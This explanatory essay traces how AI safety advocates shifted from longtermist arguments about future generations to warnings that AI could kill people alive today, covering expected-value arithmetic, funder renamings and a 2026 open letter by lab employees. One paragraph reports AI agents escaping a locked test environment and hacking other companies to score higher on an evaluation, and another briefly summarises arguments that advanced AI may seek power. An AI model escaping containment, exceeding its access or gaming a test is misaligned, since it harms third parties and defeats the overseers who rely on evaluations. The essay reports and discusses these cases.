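# Presenting AI existential risk as a threat to people alive today

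## Existential risk, longtermism and the two ways of counting lives

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction, or leave people alive but permanently strip humanity of its future. Researchers who try to prevent this, usually under the name of AI safety, have given two main reasons for caring about it. The older reason is that extinction would prevent the existence of an enormous number of people who might otherwise live in the centuries to come. The newer one is that an AI catastrophe within the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, in the worst case all eight billion. Many advocates have moved from the older reason to the newer one as forecasts have put powerful AI closer. Whether that move changes more than how the case is presented depends on a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

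The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they harm each one, and reserved the term for dangers that affect everyone and allow no recovery. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition depends on whether the damage is permanent, not on how many people die, so it includes disasters that leave survivors. In one of his examples, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to rule the world, uses surveillance or mind control to make its government proof against revolt, and permanently stops human progress, though nobody need die early. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but would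 fall outside the definition, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

AI appears twice in Bostrom's catalogue. Under sudden extinction, he lists a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far beyond human intellect) that turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem it was given. Under a different heading, a flawed superintelligence takes over and pursues its mistaken goals in a world that survives but achieves only a small part of its potential. So even in 2002, "existential risk from AI" covered both human extinction and a lasting future shaped by the wrong goals.

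The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord brought the idea to a wider readership in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would do that, but so would a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, compare the two definitions and note that both include stagnation, collapse and dystopia. They also report Ord's estimate that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, has a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the coming century.

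Usage is looser than the definitions. In *Extinction of the human species*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) grants that existential risk covers more than extinction, but he reviews only the scenarios that bear on extinction and uses the two terms interchangeably. That is reasonable in a review of extinction, but it causes confusion when a speaker gives the probability of an existential catastrophe and the audience hears the probability that everyone dies. Philosophers have not settled the finer points of the definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys rival definitions and asks, among other things, whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value.

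### The argument from the size of the future

The philosopher William MacAskill, the best-known defender of longtermism, separated a weaker and a stronger version of the view in a comment on Scott Alexander's EA Forum post *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In MacAskill's formulation, longtermism makes the protection of future generations "a key moral priority of our time", while strong longtermism makes it "the key moral priority of our time". Someone who accepts only the weaker version can still put malaria ahead of asteroids. MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker version because he is more confident of it, and he thinks the two recommend the same actions most of the time.

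The classic argument runs as follows.

1. The future could hold vastly more people than are alive today.
2. Their lives matter, and it is a loss if they never get to live.
3. We can change the probability that they live, by making extinction less likely.

If all of this is right, even a small cut in the risk of extinction does more good, on average, than almost anything we could do for people alive today.

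Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, supply the numbers for the opening premise. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, which they put at a million years, with ten billion lives per century, then about $10^{14}$ (a hundred trillion) people are still to come. Settling the solar system raises the figure to $10^{27}$. If conscious digital minds are possible and spread across the Milky Way, it reaches $10^{45}$. Greaves and MacAskill stress that these are guesses, but argue that the guesswork matters less than one might expect because the argument depends on the expected number of future people, which is the sum of each possible future's population multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years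 multiplies it by a hundred.

The most optimistic scenarios therefore make up most of the sum, and a reader may reasonably distrust an argument whose total depends on its least certain part. Greaves and MacAskill think most of their assumptions are dispensable, but they concede that the argument may need its treatment of very small probabilities of very large payoffs.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that the best way to bring more people into existence is to reduce existential risk, not to speed up progress. Faster progress would let more people live, because humanity could spread into space sooner. Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in colonising our local cluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives, even without counting digital minds. But galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could cause lasts years or decades, so a delay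 would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Ten years later, Bostrom put the point in its most quoted form in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), in a passage that Thorstad reproduces in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Even without counting space settlement or software minds, Bostrom puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than $10^{16}$ human lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of $10^{-8}$, is therefore worth at least $10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$ lives, or a hundred million.

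### Counting present people and counting everyone

The longtermist argument depends on the claim that it is a loss if future people never live. Many people doubt this, because a person who never exists can't miss anything and it is hard to say who suffers the loss.

Those who accept the claim hold an impersonal view, on which good lives count, including the lives of people who may never exist. A person-affecting view judges an outcome by what it does to people who already exist. Bostrom's 2003 version of this view formally includes people who will exist later, but he explains in a footnote why they make no difference in practice. Any action large enough to change the far future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so it produces a different set of people. None of them can complain that the action made their life worse, since without it they would not have existed. On this view,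 extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the harm.

Bostrom worked out what follows. Assuming that nobody now living will survive to enjoy the resources of the wider universe, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion or so people then alive. He placed this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should treat existential risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern". (He also noticed that the answer changes if technology might greatly extend the lives of people now living, a thought he returned to in a 2026 paper on how fast to build AI.)

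The newer argument for AI safety, which may be called the present-generation case, is that AI existential risk deserves priority because it threatens people alive today, whatever one thinks of future people. It is easy to mistake for a person-affecting view, but someone who cares a great deal about future people can also make it, by counting only people alive today and showing that the risk to them is reason enough. There are other reasons to avoid extinction besides the size of the future and the lives of present people, and Ord gives several.

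If a measure cuts the probability of human extinction by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%, it saves an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now living (0.01 × 8 billion). Using Bostrom's average of 40 years of life lost per person, that is 3.2 billion years of life. The longtermist count assumes the same cut in risk but also includes future people.

| Whose lives count | Number of lives | Worth of a one-point cut |
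|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 80 million lives |
| Future people, Earth only, a million years (Greaves and MacAskill) | $10^{14}$ | 1 trillion lives |
| Future people, Earth only (Bostrom's 2013 figure) | $10^{16}$ | 100 trillion lives |
| Future people, Milky Way with digital minds (Greaves and MacAskill) | $10^{45}$ | $10^{43}$ lives |

Even the smallest of the future populations gives a result 12,500 times larger than the count of present people. The present count is still enormous by ordinary standards. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that insecticide-treated bednets, one of the cheapest proven ways to save a life, cost about $4,000 per life saved. Saving 80 million people at that price would cost $320 billion, though bednets would not stay that cheap at such a scale.

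The difference shows most clearly when the reduction in risk is tiny. Bostrom valued a reduction of one millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives, but it is worth only 80 if we count just the people now living. If a charity could achieve that reduction for $10 million, it would be very good value on the impersonal view but poor value on the person-affecting view, at $125,000 per life.

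The lower rows of the table assume that if humanity escapes this danger, it will live out its full span. Thorstad, who argues that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk have been too high, begins with cumulative risk, the danger that builds up over many centuries. If a 1% chance of extinction remains in every century after the present danger passes, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that is a trillion lives, so cutting today's risk by one percentage point is worth 10 billion lives. If the chance is 20% per century, the expected future shrinks to about five centuries and the same cut is worth some 500 million lives, only about six times its value when counting only people alive today.

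So the astronomical figures depend on believing, as many longtermists do, that the risk is high now and will later fall very low. Alexander observes that several of their favourite phrases, such as "the precipice" and "the most important century", imply that most existential risk comes before 2100. Someone who expects the risk to stay high in every century should find that the two ways of counting give much closer results than the table suggests.

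### When a danger arrives and why it matters

Alexander's post was an early and influential plea for the newer presentation. He wrote that, when talking to people who are not philosophers, he preferred an "existential risk" framework to a longtermist one because it goes straight to the compelling problem that "you and everyone you know might die". The advice may well be good, but "existential risk" is the wrong label. Bostrom and Ord both define an existential risk as a risk to humanity's long-run potential, so the term brings in the far future just as "longtermism" does. Alexander meant the risk of extinction soon, and the two terms are easy to confuse because "existential" and "extinction" sound alike.

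The labels combine the question of when the danger arrives with the question of why it matters, and in particular whose lives make it matter. A longtermist can be more frightened than anyone of an AI system built five years from now, since a disaster then would wipe out the same long future as a disaster in five hundred years. Bostrom's 2003 argument is about this sort of case. Longtermists can also worry about harms that unfold slowly. Aird (2020), in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, quotes Ord on climate change, where the main worry is that our actions now may cause a catastrophe later, more than that humanity will end this century.

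If one counts everyone who might ever live, the date of a catastrophe makes little difference to its size, because a few decades are tiny compared with a million years. The date matters much more if one counts only people alive today. An extinction event 150 years from now would kill none of them. By the time of one 40 years from now, many of them would already have died of other causes and most of the rest would be old, whereas one in five years would take almost all their remaining years of life. The strength of the case based on people alive today therefore depends heavily on forecasts of when AI will match or exceed people at most tasks, which researchers call timelines.

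## How safety researchers came to speak of present people, 2020 to 2026

At the start of the decade, the people who promoted and funded work on AI risk mostly presented it as work for the long-term future. In a talk at Harvard, MacAskill (2020) called longtermism his biggest realisation in ten years of thinking about how to do good. By the spring of 2022, much of the effective altruism movement's money was being given in the name of longtermism. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander gave as examples the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker; MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, which came out that August; and the FTX Future Fund, which gave away part of the fortune Sam Bankman-Fried had made from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX and offered to back projects that would "improve humanity's long-term prospects".

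The projects behind the names had much nearer aims. Alexander observed that the average biosecurity project at the two funds aimed to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. Most of the longtermists he knew were trying to influence events up to the arrival of very powerful AI, which they expected within a century. Grants made for the sake of the far future therefore often funded work to protect people already alive.

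Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is one of the largest funders of AI safety, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It divided its giving along similar lines. In 2021 it changed the name of one half of its work from "near-termist" to Global Health and Wellbeing, partly because the old name gave the false impression that this work did not value future generations. It still called the other half "longtermist".

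The argument from present lives was already circulating by then. In October 2021 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. Shulman, a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said nobody needs "fancy philosophical arguments" about the size of the future to justify work on existential risk. He argued that governments already pay large sums to prevent the death of a single citizen, and that human extinction would kill all their citizens. The lives he counted were those of Americans alive today. Bostrom had founded the institute, which also produced much of the argument from future lives.

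### The posts of 2022

Within six months of one another, four people in or near the movement argued in writing for dropping the longtermist introduction. The first was Neel Nanda, who had just started work at the AI company Anthropic. In February, his *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (Nanda 2022) proposed telling newcomers about the chance of extinction within their own lifetimes and leaving out the moral philosophy. Alexander's post followed in April and appealed to "you and everyone you know".

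In *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, published in July 2022, a 23-year-old man in Britain writing as AISafetyIsNotLongtermist compared his own chance of dying from an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years with his chance of dying from other causes. He explained in the comments that he wanted to show that AI safety is a pressing problem "for people alive today", and that he considered it "misleading and harmful" for talk of longtermism to obscure this.

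That same month Claire Zabel wrote a memo for a retreat. She led the Open Philanthropy team that recruited people into the longtermist side of effective altruism, so she had more influence over the movement's public language than the other three. She published the memo on the EA Forum almost a year later, on 2 June 2023, as *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world*. (A crux is a belief that would change your conclusion if you gave it up.) In it she urged recruiters to talk more about existential risk and the arrival of world-changing technology, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. Her model message was that "you and your loved ones might literally die", and that the things you had spent your life on might be destroyed, because a small group of people were being reckless with technology.

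She addressed the memo to longtermists, as a hypothesis about how some of them could have more impact "by their lights". So she was proposing, as an experiment, a better way to recruit people to a goal that she and her readers already had. She made clear that she was not claiming, among other things, that people should stop using the words "effective altruism" and "longtermism".

Replying to Alexander that summer, MacAskill, whose own book was receiving its first reviews, suggested promoting both ideas and seeing which caught on. He leaned towards longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed, and he worried about recruiting people to a means without including the goal. If AI progress slowed and the near-term danger looked lower, he wrote, people who had joined only because of that danger would not move on to the next most useful longtermist project.

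### The extinction statement

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, until then the most famous donor in effective altruism, was soon charged with fraud and convicted a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, and millions of people used a capable AI system for the first time. Anyone who changed their language about AI risk in 2023 might have been reacting to either event, or to both.

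Part of the movement also disliked longtermism for reasons that had little to do with fraud. In February 2023, Eevee (2023) complained in *Maybe longtermism isn't for everyone* that the community was promoting longtermism aggressively. Eevee's examples were the huge tour for MacAskill's book and the fact that 80,000 Hours recommended work on existential risks above work on global poverty or factory farming.

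The bluntest appeal to people alive today came from outside that dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for about two decades, wrote in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that the most likely result of building it under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes this passage to attack it. Yudkowsky's wording is not evidence that his reasons had changed. Alexander had already named him in 2022 as someone who expected transformative AI sooner than the standard forecasts.

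On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a short preamble, the centre explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help.

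The statement gives no reason why extinction would be bad, so both longtermists and people who care only about the living could sign it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war brings to mind disasters that kill people now alive, but the statement is not evidence that its signatories had moved from longtermist reasons to concern for people alive today. Zabel posted her year-old memo on the EA Forum three days after the statement.

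### New names for the work

By the end of that year, several programmes had new names. In November 2023, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes 2023) listed the changes and described a general move from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks" (GCRs), meaning dangers that could do enormous damage across the world, whether or not humanity would recover. Barnes guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of the move. Zabel replied, as did Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The table lists the main name changes and the reasons that people involved gave for them.

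| Year | Old name | New name | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy's "near-termist" portfolio | Global Health and Wellbeing | "Near-termism" wrongly suggested indifference to future generations |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy's Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) team | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | Zabel: recruiters were already focused on catastrophic risks or AI, and the old terms described that badly |
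| 2023 | Giving What We Can's cause area "creating a better future" | Reducing global catastrophic risks | Townsend: room for donors with different values |
| 2023 | The Longtermism Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy | Emerging Challenges Fund | None for the name; Townsend explained only why his group had stopped handling the fund's publicity |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy's Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Navigating Transformative AI | To show the programme's full scope, and that the funder does not oppose AI |

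Only the middle three rows involve dropping longtermist language, and none of the new names refers to people now alive. Townsend was the most explicit about this when he explained Giving What We Can's choice. He wrote that some donors would support work on catastrophic risks to safeguard future generations, and others because they thought it the best way to help people alive today. The group wanted a heading that both could use, and it would still recommend projects that make sense only from a longtermist view. He added that Zabel's post had helped persuade his colleagues.

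Some readers doubted that much was happening. One commenter, Arepo, pointed out that the Long-Term Future Fund was still open under its old name, and that effective altruism's central organisations still seemed to favour longtermist projects.

Zabel's team was once named for a moral theory, and its work is now grouped by the dangers it addresses, which suggests a lasting change. Open Philanthropy describes the team's job as finding and supporting people who might become useful partners, critics and grantees. Until 2023 the team's title included "longtermism". In November 2025 the whole foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, the team's work now falls partly under a fund for global catastrophic risks and partly under one for AI alone.

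### AGI, a book and an open letter

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because AI companies might plausibly develop it by 2030 (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). The organisation would keep its old material online but do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

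This looks like the kind of change Zabel had called for, but the moral argument did not change. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) says the organisation still aims to do the most good for others "over the long term", and lists concern for future generations among the ideas that remain useful. To the question of whether the organisation's values had changed, its staff answered "No — not at all." They had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but AGI now seemed plausible much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before. They later made their forecast slightly later but kept the strategy. Since January 2026 the page has referred to AGI "within the next decade", and a footnote explains that the staff now think it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

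That September Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "us" in its subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, plainly includes the book's readers. Its case rests more openly on the threat to its readers' lives than that of any other document in this history. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it for a general audience and called for an international halt to building superhuman AI.

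On 21 July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden". A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

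*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the full text of the letter, which does not mention death, extinction or future generations. The signatories write that AI research may soon be automated, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that "society at large may need the option to buy time". They ask for an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but do not ask for a slowdown now.

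Signatories wrote more plainly in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and his colleague Micah Carroll feared an international race in which "we will all lose together". Another OpenAI employee looked forward to a galaxy of many coexisting superintelligences. None of the signatories Mowshowitz quotes bases an argument on the number of people who might live in the future.

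### What researchers say about their own motives

Nanda did not switch from longtermist reasons to present ones, because he had never relied on longtermist ones. In 2022 he described himself as very sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, including by adding happy people. He was vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views, and gave somewhat more weight to people alive now than to people in the near future, and far more than to people in the distant future. He thought these views made little difference to what he should work on. He signed the 2026 letter while working at Google DeepMind, and added a comment about the speed of progress and the pressure to go faster.

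A safety researcher who posts as Vanessa told Barnes much the same. She objected that calling the new language public relations implied that everyone doing the actual work was a longtermist and that only the public needed another reason. "I work on technical AI safety, and I am not a longtermist," she wrote. Another person expressed a similar view by posting as AISafetyIsNotLongtermist.

Zabel recalled that many people in her circle had come to existential risk through a general concern for others, and that some had then become longtermists who would have worked for the far future whether or not they lived at a special time. In 2022 her own aim was still to make the future better for sentient beings, but she did not think her priorities depended on effective altruism or longtermism "anymore". She had come to think that the danger was close enough to justify the same work without counting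 future people.

Others changed the wording openly. Alexander gave advice on wording, but he thought that philosophers whose real motive was longtermism should admit it. In *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program*, the foundation's staff told readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that the new name reflected no change in their view of how likely humanity is to lose control of AI, and that they still found extinction by that route "scarily plausible". Townsend explained why his employer had moved to a broader label, but he was personally disappointed by the movement's retreat from longtermism, which he finds very compelling.

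None of these people reports having stopped valuing future lives, though some safety researchers may have done so without describing it here. The first-person accounts show a change in which reason people think they need, and a good deal of relabelling by people whose reasons stayed the same.

The few people who chose to write about their motives can't represent the whole field, and impressions of the rest conflict. In the comments on his post, Nanda suspected that many self-described longtermists had real doubts and were deferring to what they saw as the movement's consensus. Another commenter had never met anyone in the field who said they were deferring on the philosophy, but had often heard people say they were unsure about the facts of AI risk. Neither had survey data to settle the question. If Nanda is right, many people could have dropped the longtermist language without changing their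 minds, because they had never held the view firmly.

### Why the change came when it did

Shorter timelines are the best-supported explanation for the change, since people who made it cite them. Zabel told Barnes that coming to expect powerful AI sooner had substantially increased her preference for the term "GCR" over "longtermism", and 80,000 Hours gave the same reason for its own change in 2025. The dates fit this explanation less neatly, however. Alexander's argument in 2022 relied on an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Cotra had circulated that estimate in 2020, the year of MacAskill's Harvard talk, so anyone who believed it could have told an audience that year that AI might kill them and everyone they knew.

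So something besides the forecasts must have changed, and Zabel listed several possibilities. By 2022 AI progress was much more visible, and more people with strong reputations were arguing for concern. Covid had made man-made pandemics more believable, and respected institutions had handled it worse than many expected. She also suggested, with a "maybe", that Brexit, Trump's presidency and the war in Ukraine had made people more used to sudden upheaval. When she published the memo in 2023, she added a note saying that AI progress now seemed to her a stronger consideration than all the rest. Her explanation is at least as much about what an audience would find believable as about what experts predicted.

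The turn to AI at 80,000 Hours also shows that short timelines alone don't explain why safety researchers began to speak of present people. An organisation can drop other causes to work on AI because it expects AI soon, yet still justify that work by appealing to the long term. For it to start talking about the people AI would kill, somebody has to decide that the longtermist reason puts listeners off or is unnecessary.

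The new language could also bring in people who had never been longtermists. Vanessa thought a focus on catastrophic risks would build a broader coalition, and Townsend's group had chosen its new heading for a similar reason. But in 2022 Zabel thought the strongest argument against her own proposal was that such people were scarce. She knew relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risks who had come in through concern about existential risk alone, and a surprisingly large share had come in through effective altruism. By 2023 she thought this was less true. So in 2022 the new language was mostly a way to attract people who had not yet joined the field.

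By 2026 many people with no obvious tie to the movement were publicly voicing concern. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by a programmer who posts as akrolsmir, copied the letter's list of signatories on the day the letter came out. It then had 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Safety researchers signed alongside recruiters, salespeople, a network engineer and a labour economist. Nobody asked the signatories what they thought of longtermism, and they were a small minority of their colleagues, 4% across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI staff by one count that Mowshowitz reproduces.

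The idea of presenting AI risk as a threat to people alive today predates the damage that FTX did to effective altruism, although outsiders might first assume that the damage explains it. Shulman's interview, the posts by Nanda, Alexander and AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, and Zabel's memo all came before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Zabel herself made this point to Barnes, adding that she had already shared a draft of her post in the summer of 2022 and that for her the change was not mostly about public relations.

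The scandal may have sped up the renamings, especially since the three that dropped longtermist language came in the year after it. Townsend denied that public relations had driven his group's decision, and no organisation in the table gave FTX as a reason. This is some evidence against the idea, but an organisation that had renamed itself to escape an embarrassing association would have little reason to say so. In the published memo, Zabel remarks that effective altruism's public relations advantage over plain existential risk had shrunk a great deal "over the last year" and had perhaps vanished. She marked some of her 2023 additions but not this one, so it is unclear whether she was thinking of FTX or wrote the line before the collapse. The record does not show how much of the 2023 renaming was due to FTX and how much to ChatGPT.

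Politics has not always favoured the present-generation case. When Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme in 2025, its staff wanted to correct the belief that they opposed AI or technological progress in general, and they said they preferred to describe what they were for, not what they were against. That is a reason to talk less about mass death, whether the victims are alive today or not yet born. The 2026 letter goes further in the same direction. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter but would have liked it to be more explicit, thinks it gained signatures by leaving out the full scope of the danger, since people could then sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face".

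Soares, in a clause-by-clause reading that Mowshowitz reprints, called the letter "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take its phrase about buying time to "address emerging risks" to mean the recent trouble with AI systems breaking out of secure environments, while signatories would privately mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. Because of it, nobody can tell from a signature whether the signatory was thinking of people alive today, future generations, or only the next security breach.

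## The case that short timelines make longtermism unnecessary

Nanda, Alexander and the others who wrote in 2022 were trying to show that people worried about AI do not need longtermism, not that longtermism is false. Their argument has three premises.

1. AI powerful enough to threaten humanity may well arrive within the lifetimes of people now living.
2. If it arrives, there is a substantial chance that it will kill everyone.
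3. Killing everyone now alive would be terrible, whatever one thinks about people not yet born.

If all three hold, preventing such a catastrophe should be a high priority for almost anyone, including someone who gives future people no weight.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise, so the argument depends on the first two, which are claims of fact. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made this point in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, in his newsletter Slow Boring (2022). He imagined someone working on bed nets who discovered a new malaria parasite that was very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people alive today. The urgent job would be to convince everyone else that the parasite was real, and nobody would need to hear the philosophy of charity that had led the discoverer to study bed nets. Yglesias thought AI risk was similar. If AI would probably take over the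 world "before your new roof needs to be replaced", that would matter to someone whose cause was fish or the arts, and to someone who cared only about herself and her family.

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Nanda proposed that two factual claims are enough to support most of what effective altruists want to conclude. The first is that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and the second is that engineered or natural disease has at least a 0.1% chance. His own guess for AI was 10 to 20%, but he argued for the lower figure because each extra claim risks losing listeners, and 1%, though still a very large risk, is easier to defend than 15%.

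His case for the 1% starts from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is physically possible. Evolution produced it by a crude search, and it had to run on little energy and fit through a birth canal, so engineers may be able to do better. A species that shares the world with a smarter one is in the position of gorillas, which survive mainly because people want them to. Nanda took the last step from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith about AI systems that are better than people at some important tasks, can make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over people. Such a system may have reason to seek power whatever its objective, and nobody yet knows how to specify the right objective reliably. Nanda thought it "by no means obvious" that the argument works, but plausible enough to justify 1%.

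Nanda also acknowledged that the moral claims he had set aside may matter much more for people who reject his two numbers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 100,000 expects 80,000 deaths among people alive today, fewer than malaria causes in two months. For that person, whether the problem deserves attention could depend on the number of future people. Nanda's version avoids a disputed ethical claim but relies on a disputed claim about technology, so it persuades only people who accept that claim.

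In *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, Seth Herd (2024) argued that most people who doubt the factual claim get stuck on the date. He described conversations that begin with someone insisting that artificial general intelligence would never kill people. Eventually it emerges that the person doesn't expect to live to see it, and so has never cared much about what it would do. Herd advised settling the date first. His evidence is his own impression of such conversations. He also thinks most people barely care about possibilities even 20 years away, which is awkward for the 2022 posts because the forecast that Alexander relied on gave AI an even chance of arriving within 30 years.

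### Where the two views would disagree

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander also claimed that longtermists and "thoughtful short-termists" seldom disagree about what to do. He allowed that a longtermist might fund a tiny increase in the rate of economic growth because the gain would compound over centuries, or might work on slowly improving a civilisation's values. But he rarely saw longtermists do either without some nearer benefit. Most were trying to steer events up to the arrival of very powerful AI, so they were planning for the same hundred years as a careful short-termist.

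He had to invent a case to make the two views diverge. Suppose you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth, and suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Both options are worth 100 million lives (1 billion × 0.1 and 10 billion × 0.01), so a short-termist has no preference. A longtermist strongly prefers the chance to prevent the war, because the war would also prevent every later generation from existing.

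Alexander pointed out that nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, and that he had added this only to make the sums balance. In practice, he thought, cutting the chance of apocalypse by one in a million is worth 7,000 present lives, which the best charities could save for about $30 million. He believed that $30 million spent well on existential risk should cut the chance by far more than one in a million. He gave no evidence for that last belief, and critics have since focused on the cost per life saved.

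His invented case also shows how delicate the agreement is. If the chance of preventing the war falls from 1% to 0.5%, the short-termist chooses to fight poverty while the longtermist still chooses to prevent the war. So the two agree only when counting present people alone already favours work on existential risk. In his reply, MacAskill doubted that they agree even now, and said that if they do, it is "a very fragile state of affairs" which more money or new evidence could easily upset. More money could upset it because funders usually support the cheapest ways to cut the risk first. As further cuts get more expensive, a short-termist will at some point go back to buying bed nets, while a longtermist will keep paying. MacAskill did agree with Alexander's main practical point, that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

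The forecaster Eli Lifland tested arguments like these in 2022 and concluded that putting existential risk first does require counting future people. Yglesias answered that putting one cause first is "a little bit fake". He thought he was already doing almost everything he could about AI risk by writing an occasional column, because a weekly one would only bore his readers. He also gave a tenth of his subscription income to global health, and neither effort took anything from the other. Nor had he ever heard anyone claim to be $75 million short of a plan that would very probably avert extinction. This reasoning suits a columnist, but a graduate has only one career, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to both AI safety and malaria.

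### One person's risk

In July 2022, an anonymous 23-year-old in Britain applied the argument to himself and published his own odds. He took Cotra's probability of AGI by 2052, a little under a half, and multiplied it by 7.9%, the chance of an existential catastrophe given AGI that he drew from Carlsmith's report. That gave him a 3.7% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within 30 years. He used British actuarial tables to estimate a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else in the same period. If he did die in those 30 years, the probability that AI would be the cause was therefore 41% (3.7 divided by 9).

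One reader objected that the 41% should not persuade anybody, because dying before 53 is unlikely and unusual causes account for a larger share of deaths at those ages. By the same method, the reader argued, a young man could show that he should worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's disease. The author largely agreed and said he had chosen the figure because it was vivid. He didn't offer it as a selfish reason to work on the problem, since one person's work barely changes their own risk. Another reader noticed that Carlsmith's 7.9% covers permanent loss of control as well as death, so the 3.7% includes some futures in which the author survives.

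A plainer comparison avoids the first of these problems. Take a 30-year-old American and look only ten years ahead. In the life tables that the US National Center for Health Statistics published for the early 2020s, about 2% of 30-year-olds die before they reach 40. (In Britain it is nearer 1%.) The corresponding risk from AI is the chance that such AI arrives within ten years multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. With the forecast Alexander used, 10% by 2031, and Carlsmith's 7.9%, the answer is

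$$0.10 \times 0.079 \approx 0.8\%.$$

In 2022, by the estimates the argument's supporters preferred, AI was less than half as likely as all other causes combined to kill a 30-year-old American within the decade. That was still a serious danger by ordinary standards. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly 0.12% of the population over ten years, so the estimated risk from AI was six or seven times larger.

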